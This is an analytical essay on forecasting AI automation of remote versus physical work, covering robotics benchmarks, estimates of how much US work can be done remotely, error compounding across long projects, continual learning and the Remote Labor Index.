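A robot that thinks for a minute before acting, as a chatbot safely can, may respond to a scene that has since changed. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a test in which eight AI models had to navigate difficult simulated city routes. They finished safely 19.8% of the time when the simulator paused to let them think. When it kept running, this fell to 0.7%, and collisions rose twelvefold.

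Robots also wear out, their motors heat up and their cameras shift, so the same command can produce a different movement in the afternoon than in the morning. In one study run in simulation, changes to hardware and set-up alone cut the success rate of eight robot models from 93% to 51%.

Many physical mistakes are also irreversible, so the acceptable error rate depends on the job. The company Sunday reports that its robot folds laundry successfully 99.1% of the time in unfamiliar homes. That is about one failure in 111 attempts, which matters little when folding towels. A care robot that lifted a patient ten times a day with the same success rate would fail about every 11 days. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Béchard interviewed the designer of a test that robots had beaten within months. The designer still named reliability and safety as the biggest bottleneck, and said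 that each step towards handling new conditions seems to take ten times as much data.

Of the three explanations, the one based on data and practice has the best experimental support. The physical constraints are also real, and more data won't remove all of them. Evolution may explain why people need so little practice, but it gives forecasters little to measure.

### Where robots stand in late 2026

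Figure's 56% comes from 237 successes in 420 trials, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The scoring was strict, since the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to tidy a living room, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. But the trials covered only three of the many chores in a cleaner's job (tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds), and Figure had trained the robots on all three elsewhere.

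The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition held in a simulator, covers 100 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026) describes the ninth-place entry, which fully completed 27.3% of its attempts. For most tasks, the team used a model trained on recordings of people controlling the robot. On 14 tasks where this model did badly, they used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, which received camera images and sent movement goals to the robot through software tools.

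Astra scored 0.639 on those tasks, where 1 means meeting every goal, and the specialised model scored 0.108. Larchenko and colleagues had picked tasks that the specialised model was bad at, so the comparison favours Astra. The result is still striking, because they gave Astra no robot training beyond practice sessions and its own notes. But Astra was far too slow to be useful. The simulator paused while Astra was thinking, and a typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than real time, and cost tens of dollars. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that AI agents controlling a real robot arm needed about 30 minutes for tasks that take a person 20 seconds.

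Robots do much better in factories, where the work is narrow. In a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure's earlier robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. BMW added safety barriers around it. In China, a robot cut the time to tap holes in a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to as little as 12.9, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). In another trial, the same type of robot did 2,283 tasks without an error, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 760. These performance figures are the companies' own. The manager of another robot maker told Xinhua that its machines can't run a whole production process without people.

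Driverless cars are the clearest case of AI doing a physical job commercially. Waymo's service was open in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Driving requires good perception and very few mistakes, but the car needs only to steer, accelerate and brake. Physical jobs therefore won't all be automated after remote ones, and those that need few kinds of movement may be automated well before those that need hands.

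### How many years apart

A forecaster who expects AI to automate remote work before physical work still has to estimate how long the gap will be. Epoch AI, a research group, expects that AI may automate a large share of knowledge work before physical jobs, but doesn't say how many years earlier. Erdil also predicts an order but gives no dates.

The gap between two abilities and the rates at which they are improving give a rough estimate of how many years one lags behind the other. METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a finding that these lengths are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning tasks, but are growing at similar rates. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If the length doubles every seven months, the lag is 3.1 to 3.9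 years. If it doubles every four months, as METR has measured since 2023, the lag is 1.8 to 2.2 years.

That gap is between two kinds of remote work. Robots have a worse version of the same problem, since they lack easy access to the state of the world, automatic checks, plentiful data and inexpensive practice. If they improve at a similar rate, a lag of more than two to four years seems likely, but this estimate depends mostly on that assumption. The lag also covers only ability, and somebody then has to build the robots. China's government was aiming for the capacity to deploy about 10,000 humanoids and similar machines by the end of 2026.

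### The case for including physical work

A milestone that excludes physical work leaves out most work, because Epoch AI estimates that people can do only about a third of US job tasks remotely. Someone who hears that AI "can do any job" may not realise that the claim excludes nurses, cooks and electricians.

Remote work is also a poor proxy for work that needs no dexterity. Erdil notes that teachers and pharmacists usually work in person even though their jobs don't require difficult movements. If physical work is excluded because robots are bad at using their hands, that reason doesn't apply to these jobs.

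Robots might also catch up quickly once AI does the engineering, as Aschenbrenner expects. In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 could not do any of a set of robot-dog programming tasks by itself, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). By May 2026, Opus 4.7 could do all but one. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 took under 10 minutes on the four tasks that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team using AI in 2025 and 361 minutes for the team without it. Narayanan warns against complacency by pointing to computer vision, which was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book.

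However, Anthropic also found that its models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but they succeed when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. Better engineering would help produce such controllers, but it wouldn't immediately produce factories, spare parts or safety records, which can take years to build up. Waymo, for example, started testing on public roads more than 15 years ago.

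The better choice is to leave physical work out of the milestone and forecast it separately. If a definition included plumbing, the date it was met would depend partly on the supply of motors, and anyone using it as a warning about AI would get the warning late. But whoever announces the milestone should call it a remote-work milestone, not "human-level AI". A definition could also include in-person jobs that need little dexterity, if it lists them.

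### When a person drives a robot from a screen

The company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot. Owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise chores that the robot can't yet handle. Someone who steers a robot from another city or flies a drone from an office works entirely through a computer and an internet connection, so both jobs are remote work under a literal reading of the definition.

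If remote robot operators' jobs count, the definition includes physical work again, because an AI would have to load a dishwasher to replace the operator. The BEHAVIOR Challenge is close to a test of this job. People recorded 200 demonstrations of each task by controlling the simulated robot, and the AI has one and a half times their average duration to finish. Larchenko and colleagues' system completed about a quarter of its attempts, even though the simulator paused while Astra was computing. An AI could therefore be excellent at office work and still fail as a robot operator.

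The effect on the 50-job test proposed earlier depends on when the list of jobs was drawn up. If one remote worker in 1,000 drives a machine, the sample has only about a 5% chance of including any. If new jobs can be added to the list and the share grows to one in 20, the sample will include two or three on average, and failing those would use up about half of the failures the AI is allowed.

A simple rule is to exclude jobs where the worker steers a machine's movements in real time and keep jobs where the worker only interprets information or gives instructions.

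| Worker | Remote by the letter | Counts under the narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who moves a home robot's arms to load a dishwasher | Yes | No |
| Pilot who flies a survey drone by hand from an office | Yes | No |
| Analyst who checks the drone's photographs for roof damage | Yes | Yes |
| Supervisor who approves or corrects the plans of ten robots | Yes | Yes |
| Technician who repairs the robots on site | No | No |

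This puts the line roughly where Anthropic found the difference in ability, between controlling a robot's joints directly and supervising a controller. Some jobs will still involve both. A supervisor who takes over the controls twice a day could count if steering takes up less than, say, a tenth of their hours.

Forecasters of physical automation also have to account for people who operate robots remotely. Salvador argues that anyone judging a robot's autonomy and cost must count the remote operator's involvement. If an operator in another city does half of a household's chores through a NEO robot, the robot has automated at most the other half.

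## How to measure the share of work that can be done remotely

Once a definition leaves out physical work, somebody has to work out how much work is left. Published figures for the United States run from about 10% to 46%, mostly because they measure different things. Getting a usable number takes four steps:

1. Choose a unit: tasks, jobs, hours or wages.
2. Classify each task or occupation as remote or not.
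3. Weight the results, so that an occupation with a million workers counts for more than one with a thousand.
4. Check the total against what people actually do.

### Choosing the unit

A surveyor might spend 20 hours a week measuring sites, 12 drawing plans, 5 writing reports and 3 answering clients' emails. Three of the four tasks can be done remotely, so the remote share is 75% by tasks. It is 50% by hours and zero by jobs, because nobody could hold this job without visiting the sites.

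The remote-work milestone is about jobs, so the last answer is the relevant one for deciding whether the surveyor's job is on the list. Someone selling AI that draws plans would care more about the hours.

### Classifying whole occupations

The best-known estimate is in Dingel and Neiman's *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), a study of how much of the economy could continue under social distancing. The two economists used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of nearly 1,000 occupations and their tasks. O*NET doesn't record whether people can do a job at home, so they looked for survey answers that ruled it out. For example, they excluded an occupation if its workers used email less than once a month on average, if they dealt with violent people at least once a week, or if most of them worked outdoors every day.

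Dingel and Neiman counted every remaining occupation as one that people could do entirely at home, then combined this list with data on employment in each occupation. They found that 37% of US jobs qualified and that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages. The average job on the list therefore pays about 45% more than the average job off it. If total US wages are $18 trillion a year, the figure Mechanize's founders use, the jobs on the list pay about $8.3 trillion.

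Dingel and Neiman's method counts a job as doable from home unless one of its questions happens to rule it out. Teachers use email and mostly work indoors, so the questions don't rule them out. The method classified 98% of jobs in education, training and libraries as doable from home.

### Classifying tasks

In a January 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every task in O*NET as remote or not, based on the task's description. The model labelled 34% of tasks as remote.

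Barnett then looked at the most important tasks in each occupation. The top three tasks could all be done remotely in only 18% of occupations, and the top five in only 13%.

Remote tasks are concentrated in certain occupations. If the 34% of tasks that are remote were scattered at random, about 0.5% of occupations (0.34^5) would have all of their top five tasks remote, but Barnett found 13%. For the top three tasks, random scattering would give 3.9%, compared with the 18% he found. Among occupations whose top three tasks are all remote, 72% (13 divided by 18) also have a remote fourth and fifth task, while only 12% would if remote tasks were scattered at random.

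Remote tasks cluster in certain occupations, but 87% of occupations have at least one task in their top five that someone has to do in person. Some of these occupations, such as roofing, probably have no important remote tasks, and the others mix remote and in-person tasks.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many occupations mix remote and non-remote tasks. It assumes that each occupation has its own share of remote tasks, and that these shares follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with an average of 34%. If the spread is set to match Barnett's finding that the top three tasks are all remote in 18% of occupations, the model predicts 13% for the top five, which matches his other figure. It also predicts that 42% of occupations have no remote tasks in their top five and 45% have a mixture. Over a longer list of 20 tasks, about two-thirds of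 occupations would be mixed. Barnett published his labels, so anyone who needs a firmer number can count the mixed occupations directly.

The 13% is also sensitive to labelling mistakes. Barnett checked a small random sample of labels by hand and thought they looked accurate, but he doesn't give an error rate. If GPT-4o mislabelled 5% of remote tasks as non-remote, an occupation with five remote tasks would have a 77% chance of passing (0.95^5), and the true share would be nearer 17%. Mislabelling non-remote tasks as remote would offset some of this.

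### Weighting the results

Part of the difference between Dingel and Neiman's 37% and Barnett's 13% could be due to weighting. The 37% is a share of jobs, although Epoch AI calls it a share of occupations in one place. The 13% is a share of occupations, and Barnett doesn't mention weighting it by employment.

Weighting probably can't explain the whole gap, though. If all-remote occupations employed, on average, twice as many people as other occupations, they would account for 23% of jobs. To reach 37%, they would have to employ almost four times as many.

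The 34% figure has a similar problem because it counts tasks rather than the time people spend on them. The surveyor's three remote tasks would raise the national share of tasks far more than the national share of hours. Barnett still uses the 34% figure as the remote share of work in a model of economic growth.

### Why pandemic standards give a higher number

Barnett attributes the gap to the different standards the two estimates use. In 2020, the alternative to a video lesson was often no lesson, so a teacher who could teach by video counted as able to work from home. Someone judging whether AI could replace that teacher has to ask whether video lessons are good enough in an ordinary year.

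Telework figures support this explanation. The Council of Economic Advisers (2025), in *How Remote Work is Reshaping the Economy*, reports that 35.4% of employees teleworked because of COVID-19 in May 2020. That is close to Dingel and Neiman's 37%, so their estimate was about right for what people could do remotely in an emergency. The two figures would be slightly further apart if the 35.4% included the many people who were out of work by then because their jobs had to be done in person. By September 2022, the share of employees teleworking because of COVID-19 had fallen to 5.2%.

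Education has returned almost completely to in-person work. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 15.0% of people in education, training and library occupations did at least some paid work at home during the survey week in 2025, and 4.2% did all of it there. Both figures are far below 98%. An AI that could teach a class by video would meet the 2020 standard, but most schools have since decided that they want an adult in the classroom.

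The share of wage and salary workers who say they could work at home has also risen, from 29 percent in 2017–18 to 36.9 percent in 2024–25 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *29 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home*, 2019; *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home*). The newer figure is almost identical to Dingel and Neiman's, but this is partly a coincidence, because they counted jobs that could be done entirely from home, while a worker who says yes may mean one day a week. The increase can't be entirely due to people changing occupations. Many employers bought equipment and learned to manage people at a distance, so jobs that were not remote in 2018 became partly remote without much change in the work. This is another reason to put a date on the list of jobs.

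### Checking against what people do

Even estimates of how much work Americans already do at home depend on the unit of measurement. *More Americans Worked From Home In 2025, Despite Return-To-Office Push* (Allwork.Space, 2026) reports the highest of three figures, from a government survey of how people spend their time. The survey counts anyone who worked at home for part of the day, presumably including people who went to the office and answered emails in the evening. *The Great Shift to Remote Work Has Hit a New Normal* (Fox, 2025) gives two lower figures, one from the Census Bureau and one from a monthly survey by the group WFH Research.

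| Measure | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time workers who did some work at home on an average day | 34.9% | 2025 | Allwork.Space |
| Full paid days that people worked at home | 27.7% | January–August 2025 | Fox |
| Workers who did any paid work at home that week | 22.4% | 2025 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Working hours that people spent working at home | 15.5% | 2025 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
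| Workers who worked mainly from home | 13.3% | 2024 | Fox |
| Workers who did all their hours at home | 10.5% | 2025 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

These rates have barely moved in 2026. The share of work hours teleworked was again 15.5% in March, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average weekly hours of work and percent of hours teleworked* (2026). The newest overall rate is 22.2% for July, according to wfh.team's copy of the bureau's data, *22.2% of people at work teleworked for pay in July 2026* (2026).

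The choice of unit explains only part of the spread. In September 2024, the WFH Research survey put remote work at 27.7% of paid workdays, while the official survey put it at 16.4% of hours, and the Council of Economic Advisers could not explain the difference. The two surveys' estimates are much closer for people who work entirely remotely. *All Full-Time Wage and Salary Workers* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026) puts the fully remote share of full-time employees between 10.2% and 13.3% in the first five months of 2026, and the official figure for full-time workers in 2025 was 10.6%. The fully remote share is therefore the better measure for forecasters who need a number that depends less on the choice of survey.

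The occupations that people do remotely are mostly the ones you would expect, but the rates are lower than the work itself would suggest. These are the Bureau of Labor Statistics' averages for 2025:

| Occupation group | Any work at home | All hours at home | Share of hours at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 65.4% | 36.1% | 49.3% |
| Business and financial operations | 55.9% | 27.9% | 39.8% |
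| Legal | 52.7% | 19.5% | 31.8% |
| Office and administrative support | 25.1% | 14.0% | 18.9% |
| Education, training and library | 15.0% | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 13.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Construction and extraction | 3.4% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

Telework rates underestimate how much work AI could do without a body, because they leave out work that could be done remotely but is done in an office, such as a programmer writing code at an office desk. Only about half of the hours in computer and mathematical occupations count as telework. In finance and insurance, 41.0% of workers did no work at home, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *52.5 percent of workers in financial activities teleworked in June 2026* (2026). Employers have reasons to want people in the office. The Council of Economic Advisers points to research showing that remote work reduces collaboration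 and that less experienced workers are especially likely to miss out on feedback and mentoring. Those are reasons to bring in a junior analyst, but they wouldn't stop an AI from doing the analysis.

These figures also include some work that AI couldn't do. The bureau counts everyone who "teleworked or worked at home for pay", which presumably covers childminders and people paid to care for a relative. About 872,000 of the 16.6 million people who worked entirely at home were in service occupations, and nearly half of those were in healthcare support. Removing service, construction, farming, repair, production and transport workers lowers the fully remote share from 10.5% to 9.7%. This excludes a few people who do work at a screen, but the lower figure is closer to what the milestone means by remote work.

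Weighting by wages raises the totals considerably. Using data from 2023–24, the Council of Economic Advisers found that people who work remotely at least some of the time earn 74% more per hour than people who don't. If that still held in 2025, they earned about 35% of all wages. They worked about two-thirds of their hours at home, so roughly 23% of all wages paid for work actually done there. On total wages of $18 trillion, that is about $4.1 trillion, or half the sum based on Dingel and Neiman's list.

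### Other countries

Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries and found that poorer countries have a smaller share of jobs that people can do at home. More of their workers farm, build or sell things in person. The method assumes that an occupation involves the same work everywhere, which probably makes the shares for poor countries too high. For example, a clerk who keeps records on paper can't work from home as easily as one who uses a spreadsheet.

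The International Labour Organization estimated in 2020 that about 18% of the world's workers, roughly half the US share, had jobs that could be done from home and lived in countries with the infrastructure to do so. The infrastructure condition is a little too strict for the milestone. A bookkeeper with an unreliable internet connection can't work from home, but an AI in a data centre could still do the books if the client could send them.

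Actual rates of remote work differ even between similar economies. In Canada, 17.4% of employed people usually worked most of their hours at home in May 2025, down from 18.7% a year earlier, according to HCAMag's *How many workers are still working from home?* The most comparable US figure is the Census Bureau's 13.3%.

### Which number answers which question

The 50-job test proposed earlier draws on jobs that people did fully remotely in January 2026, so it covers only about one US worker in ten. If the mix of jobs was the same as in 2025, a typical sample would include about ten jobs in management, eight in business and finance, seven in computing and mathematics, seven in office support, five in sales and 13 in other fields. Two or three of those 13 would be service jobs, and whoever runs the test should replace any that involve childminding. Passing the test would show little about whether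 a system can teach, because only about one job in the sample would be in teaching.

To cover office workers as well, the test could draw from occupations whose main tasks can all be done remotely, wherever people actually do them. That would better match "jobs that people can do remotely", but it would first require weighting Barnett's occupations by employment.

| Question | Figure to use |
|---|---|
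| How many people already hold fully remote jobs? | About 10% of US workers |
| How much working time do people already spend working at home? | 15.5% of US hours |
| How many kinds of job could AI do completely without a body? | About 13% of US occupations, judging by their top five tasks |
| How much of the work listed in job descriptions is remote? | 34% of US tasks |
| How many jobs could people do from home in an emergency? | 37% of US jobs |
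| How much pay goes to remote work? | About 23% of US wages for work people do at home now, and 46% for all jobs they could do there in an emergency |
| How much of the world's workforce could work from home? | About 18% |

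## Whether to count automated tasks or replaced employees

Someone tracking AI's progress through these jobs can count either the tasks AI can do or the employees it can replace. Suppose a bookkeeper at a small construction firm has 20 recurring tasks of equal length, and an AI does 18 of them just as well. The AI has automated 90% of the job's tasks but replaced no employees, because the firm still needs a bookkeeper for half a day a week.

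In an October 2025 interview quoted by Willison, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that an agent should be "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire", and that agents couldn't yet fill that role. Studies of which jobs AI might affect usually count tasks instead. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans accepts these studies as a guide to where AI might be useful, but warns against treating a job as a checklist of tasks to cross off one by one.

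### What a job includes besides its tasks

A bookkeeper may know that one supplier often sends the same bill twice under different numbers, and that the owner wants a phone call before any large payment, even though nobody has written this down. Austin Vernon's essay *Integrating AI Agents into Companies* (2024) explains that asking a colleague is usually easier than keeping a manual up to date. An AI that matches invoices perfectly may still pay that supplier twice if nobody has told it about the duplicate bills.

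The bookkeeper also chooses what to do next. If a letter from the tax office arrives on payday, the task list doesn't show whether to deal with the letter or payroll first, or whether to interrupt the owner. Other parts of the job depend on colleagues. If a site manager never sends receipts, the bookkeeper has to remind them and judge how hard to push.

Somebody also has to answer for the result. If the tax return is wrong, the bookkeeper has to explain and correct it, and might lose their job. A firm can't discipline an AI in the same way, so it will probably make a manager responsible, and a sensible manager will check the work, which is a new human task. Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI starts to read scans, and the hospital has to decide whether the radiologist should also monitor the model or leave that to a specialist.

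Researchers have more evidence about two other things a job requires, which are catching one's own mistakes and learning from experience.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a project has 50 steps, each depending on the one before, and an AI gets each step right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the AI gets the whole project right about 22% of the time (0.97^50). To get 90% of projects right, it would need about 99.8% accuracy on each step, or one error in roughly 475 steps.

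People aren't that accurate either. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 short questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Human testers with only pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, even after the researchers dropped those that people found hard. Someone who got 90.8% of steps right and never caught an error would finish fewer than 1% of 50-step projects correctly. People manage long projects because they and their colleagues catch most of the mistakes.

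The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Each question came in four closely related versions, and Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model got all four versions right four times each. On this stricter test, the same five models averaged 86%.

If all 16 answers had been independent, the average would have been about 60%. Four independent answers would have given 88%, close to the actual result. So a model that got one version right nearly always got it right again, and one that got it wrong usually failed again. But failing one version only weakly predicted failing the other three. Giving the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, four tries at a question instead of one raised its success rate only from 97.8% to 97.9%.

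This is bad news for long projects. Errors on different steps may be close to independent, as the 22% calculation assumes, but trying the same step again helps much less than it would if each attempt were independent. (A misunderstanding of the whole project is another matter, since it could spoil every step at once.)

Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict test came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes. The third column below therefore assumes that the AI would repeat half of its errors on any retry. Each figure is the chance of getting the whole 50-step project right if the AI or a checker catches errors before the next step begins.

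| Share of errors caught | AI retries once, attempts independent | AI retries once, half of errors repeat | A person fixes each caught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Half | 46% | 32% | 47% |
| 90% | 83% | 43% | 86% |
| All | 96% | 46% | 100% |

An AI that repeats half of its errors fails more than half of its projects if it can only retry, even if every error is caught. If 90% of errors are instead caught and passed to a person, it gets 86% of projects right and interrupts someone about 1.35 times per project. Whether it has replaced an employee then depends on how much supervision the definition allows.

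To ask for help at the right moment, an AI has to detect when it might be wrong. In Kelly and colleagues' study, most errors came without a warning. An AI judge found that OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative answer on 7% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and Anthropic's on 39%. Nobody labelled the correct answers, so Anthropic's models may just hedge more in general.

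The exam probably overstates how often AI gets ordinary office work wrong, because it includes only questions that at least one model had failed, the models had no tools, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But remote workers read charts, forms and screens all day, and extra reasoning doesn't help models much with those. Cutting the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reduced its score on the strict test by 42.4 percentage points for mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 points for visual ones.

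### Whether AI can learn on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI couldn't replace most office workers until it could learn on the job as they do, an ability researchers call continual learning. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, and he rated the models five out of ten at simple tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. A model could pick up his preferences during a session but lost them when the session ended, so he still hired a person.

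Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next one. No student would learn to play from the notes, however good they were. He estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped at that point, because AI would do many subtasks fairly well but couldn't build up the context an employee has.

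The main disagreement is over how much AI learning differs from human learning. In a reply below the essay, Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher, argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that AI could do the same through reinforcement learning. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each example, but Greenblatt considered these differences of degree and thought both were improving. He also suspected that some simple extra training would fix Patel's podcast problems. He thought models failed at software engineering mostly because they were confused or bad at acting as agents, rather than because they didn't learn on the job.

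Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. A commenter who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, gave the same odds of this happening by the end of 2028, arguing that AI would by then be speeding up AI research.

Since then, agents that keep their own notes have become common. After a task, such an agent can save a lesson or procedure and load it when a similar task comes up, without any change to the model itself. This is more than Patel had in 2025, but the notes can mislead the agent. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how, if all of an agent's tasks share one memory, a rule learned while fixing one type of programming error can end up in the instructions for an unrelated task. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that earlier studies in this area reported success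 on single trials, so they didn't show whether memory makes an agent more reliable.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to testing what Patel described. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of assignments covering 89 roles. Each series has five levels, and later levels build on knowledge from earlier ones. Agents could keep notes and skills between assignments. They had to pass each level to reach the next, and got feedback and a second attempt whenever they failed. Counting second attempts, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the series. Across 17 systems, the second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

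An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level would pass 46% of the levels and finish 24% of the series, which is almost the same result. The headline scores are therefore no evidence that the agent improved with experience, though later levels may have been harder. The exam didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which may well do better.

Patel's complaint that users are stuck with the abilities a model comes with is now out of date, but his view that written notes are a poor substitute for practice has held up better. AI might not need to learn as well as a person does, though, because thousands of copies can pool what they learn. Pooling would help a great deal with tax law or a popular accounting program, but much less with what one building firm's owner wants, since only the copies working there would learn it.

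### Whether drop-in workers would arrive with a jump

Aschenbrenner predicted that the economic value of AI might rise suddenly, in what he called a "sonic boom." Companies would have to change their workflows and build a lot of software to use the weaker models that came before the drop-in worker, which would be easy to adopt. If developers built the drop-in worker before companies had finished adapting to those models, much of the work the models could do would not yet be automated, and the drop-in worker could take it over quickly.

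The jump is larger if drop-in workers arrive before most firms have adapted to weaker models. Suppose 100 firms could use AI, and ten a year finish adapting to the weaker models. If a drop-in worker arrives after three years, 70 firms have yet to adapt, but if it arrives after eight years, only 20 do.

The reliability arithmetic gives some support to the idea of a jump. If accuracy on each step rises from 97% to 99%, success on the 50-step project rises from 22% to 61%, so a small improvement can turn an AI that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. But the accuracy needed depends on the project's length. At 97% accuracy, the AI gets a five-step project right 86% of the time. Short, well-documented jobs could be automated earlier than long ones, which would spread the jump over several years.

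Vernon's essay argues the opposite, that companies have to reorganise around AI to get most of the benefit. Suppose a project has five stages, and each takes a person one day, followed by a day's wait for a colleague's review, so the project takes ten days. If an AI replaces the person and does each stage in ten minutes, the project still takes about five days, nearly all of it waiting. If automatic tests also replace the reviews, the project takes about an hour.

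*Integrating AI Agents into Companies* recommends several changes of this kind. Companies should write down what their employees know, agree on tests before work starts, release results gradually while watching for errors, and cut most low-level meetings. Agents should be able to stop work when they are unsure, as Waymo's cars do when they consult a human operator. A company that did all this wouldn't replace its employees one for one with agents. Some jobs, such as coordinating reviews, would disappear because nobody would need the work any more.

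Vernon is probably right about where most of the gain comes from, but that doesn't rule out a jump. A firm could save on wages soon after a drop-in worker arrived, then spend years reorganising to benefit from its speed.

Agents in late 2026 still needed a lot of integration. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, which relays a report by The Information, OpenAI was building a data platform called Athena so that its agents would guess less about a company's data. At least one customer had found OpenAI's data-analysis agent too inaccurate. Aschenbrenner expected the models before the drop-in worker to need this kind of help, so the report is consistent with his prediction. But the more of this work companies do now, the smaller the jump will be when the drop-in worker arrives.

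### When the last tenth becomes the job

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". He expected the remaining 10% to grow until it filled the workday. Gans replies that the firm might instead need fewer people.

Suppose a lawyer spends nine hours per case reviewing documents and one hour on strategy, and AI takes over the review. The lawyer can now handle ten cases in the time one used to take. The firm needs as many lawyers as before only if it gets ten times as many cases. If lower prices double the number of cases, it needs a fifth as many lawyers. If the lawyers also spend two hours per case on strategy instead of one, it needs two-fifths as many.

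Gans and the economist Avi Goldfarb give a reason lawyers might spend longer on strategy. They use the "O-ring" model of production, in which one badly done task reduces the value of all the others. Suppose a case has ten tasks, each done at 90% of the ideal quality, and these qualities multiply. The result is worth 35% of the ideal. If AI raises nine of the tasks to 99%, the result is worth 82%. Raising the last task from 90% to 99% would have added 3.5 percentage points before automation but now adds 8.2, so good human work on that task is worth more than twice as much as before.

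The lawyer's pay won't necessarily rise too. Gans draws on work by economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on how much expertise the remaining tasks need. If software takes over the routine part of an accounting clerk's job, fewer people are qualified to do the rest, so wages can rise while employment falls. If it takes over the hardest part of a job instead, more people can do what remains, so wages can fall while employment rises. The effect on pay becomes harder to predict once the firm can credibly threaten to automate the last task.

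Employment and wages are poor guides to how close AI is to doing a whole job, because both can stay high while AI does nine-tenths of the work, and neither shows whether AI will soon be able to do the rest.

### What to record

The remote-work milestone should count jobs that AI can do in full, because an AI that needs a person for the last tenth of a job is not a drop-in replacement for an employee. But this count scores an AI that can do 90% of a job the same as one that can do 10%, so anyone tracking progress should also record how much human time goes into each unit of output.

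For example, suppose ten people, each working 40 hours a week, process 1,000 insurance claims. With AI, four people can process the same number.

| | Before AI | With AI, 1,000 claims | With AI, 2,500 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Human minutes per claim | 24 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Whole jobs the AI can hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By headcount, AI has replaced six people if the number of claims stays the same and nobody if it grows to 2,500, although the AI is equally capable in both cases. Human time per claim falls by 60% either way. This measure has to include time spent by everyone who checks the AI's work, answers its questions or maintains its instructions. Otherwise, a company could improve the figure just by moving that work to another department.

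## Testing AI on complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) matches the wording of the remote-work milestone more closely than other benchmarks do. It gives an AI agent a whole project of the kind clients commission from freelancers online, and people judge whether a client would accept the result. The research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025, when the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, the best score was 41.3%.

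Scale AI explained that the designers chose freelance work because each project already has a clear brief, a price and something to deliver. Few employers could provide all three for a week of a salaried bookkeeper's work.

### How the researchers chose and judged the projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects this way, discarded those that were incomplete or could not be repeated as a test, and added a few dozen examples of digital work from elsewhere. The final set has 240 projects, including animated advertisements, engineering models, floor plans, browser games and data dashboards.

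Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher (28.9 hours and $633) because a few projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. The projects total over 6,000 hours of work and about $144,000 in fees, or roughly $22 an hour, so AI has to compete with fairly cheap human labour.

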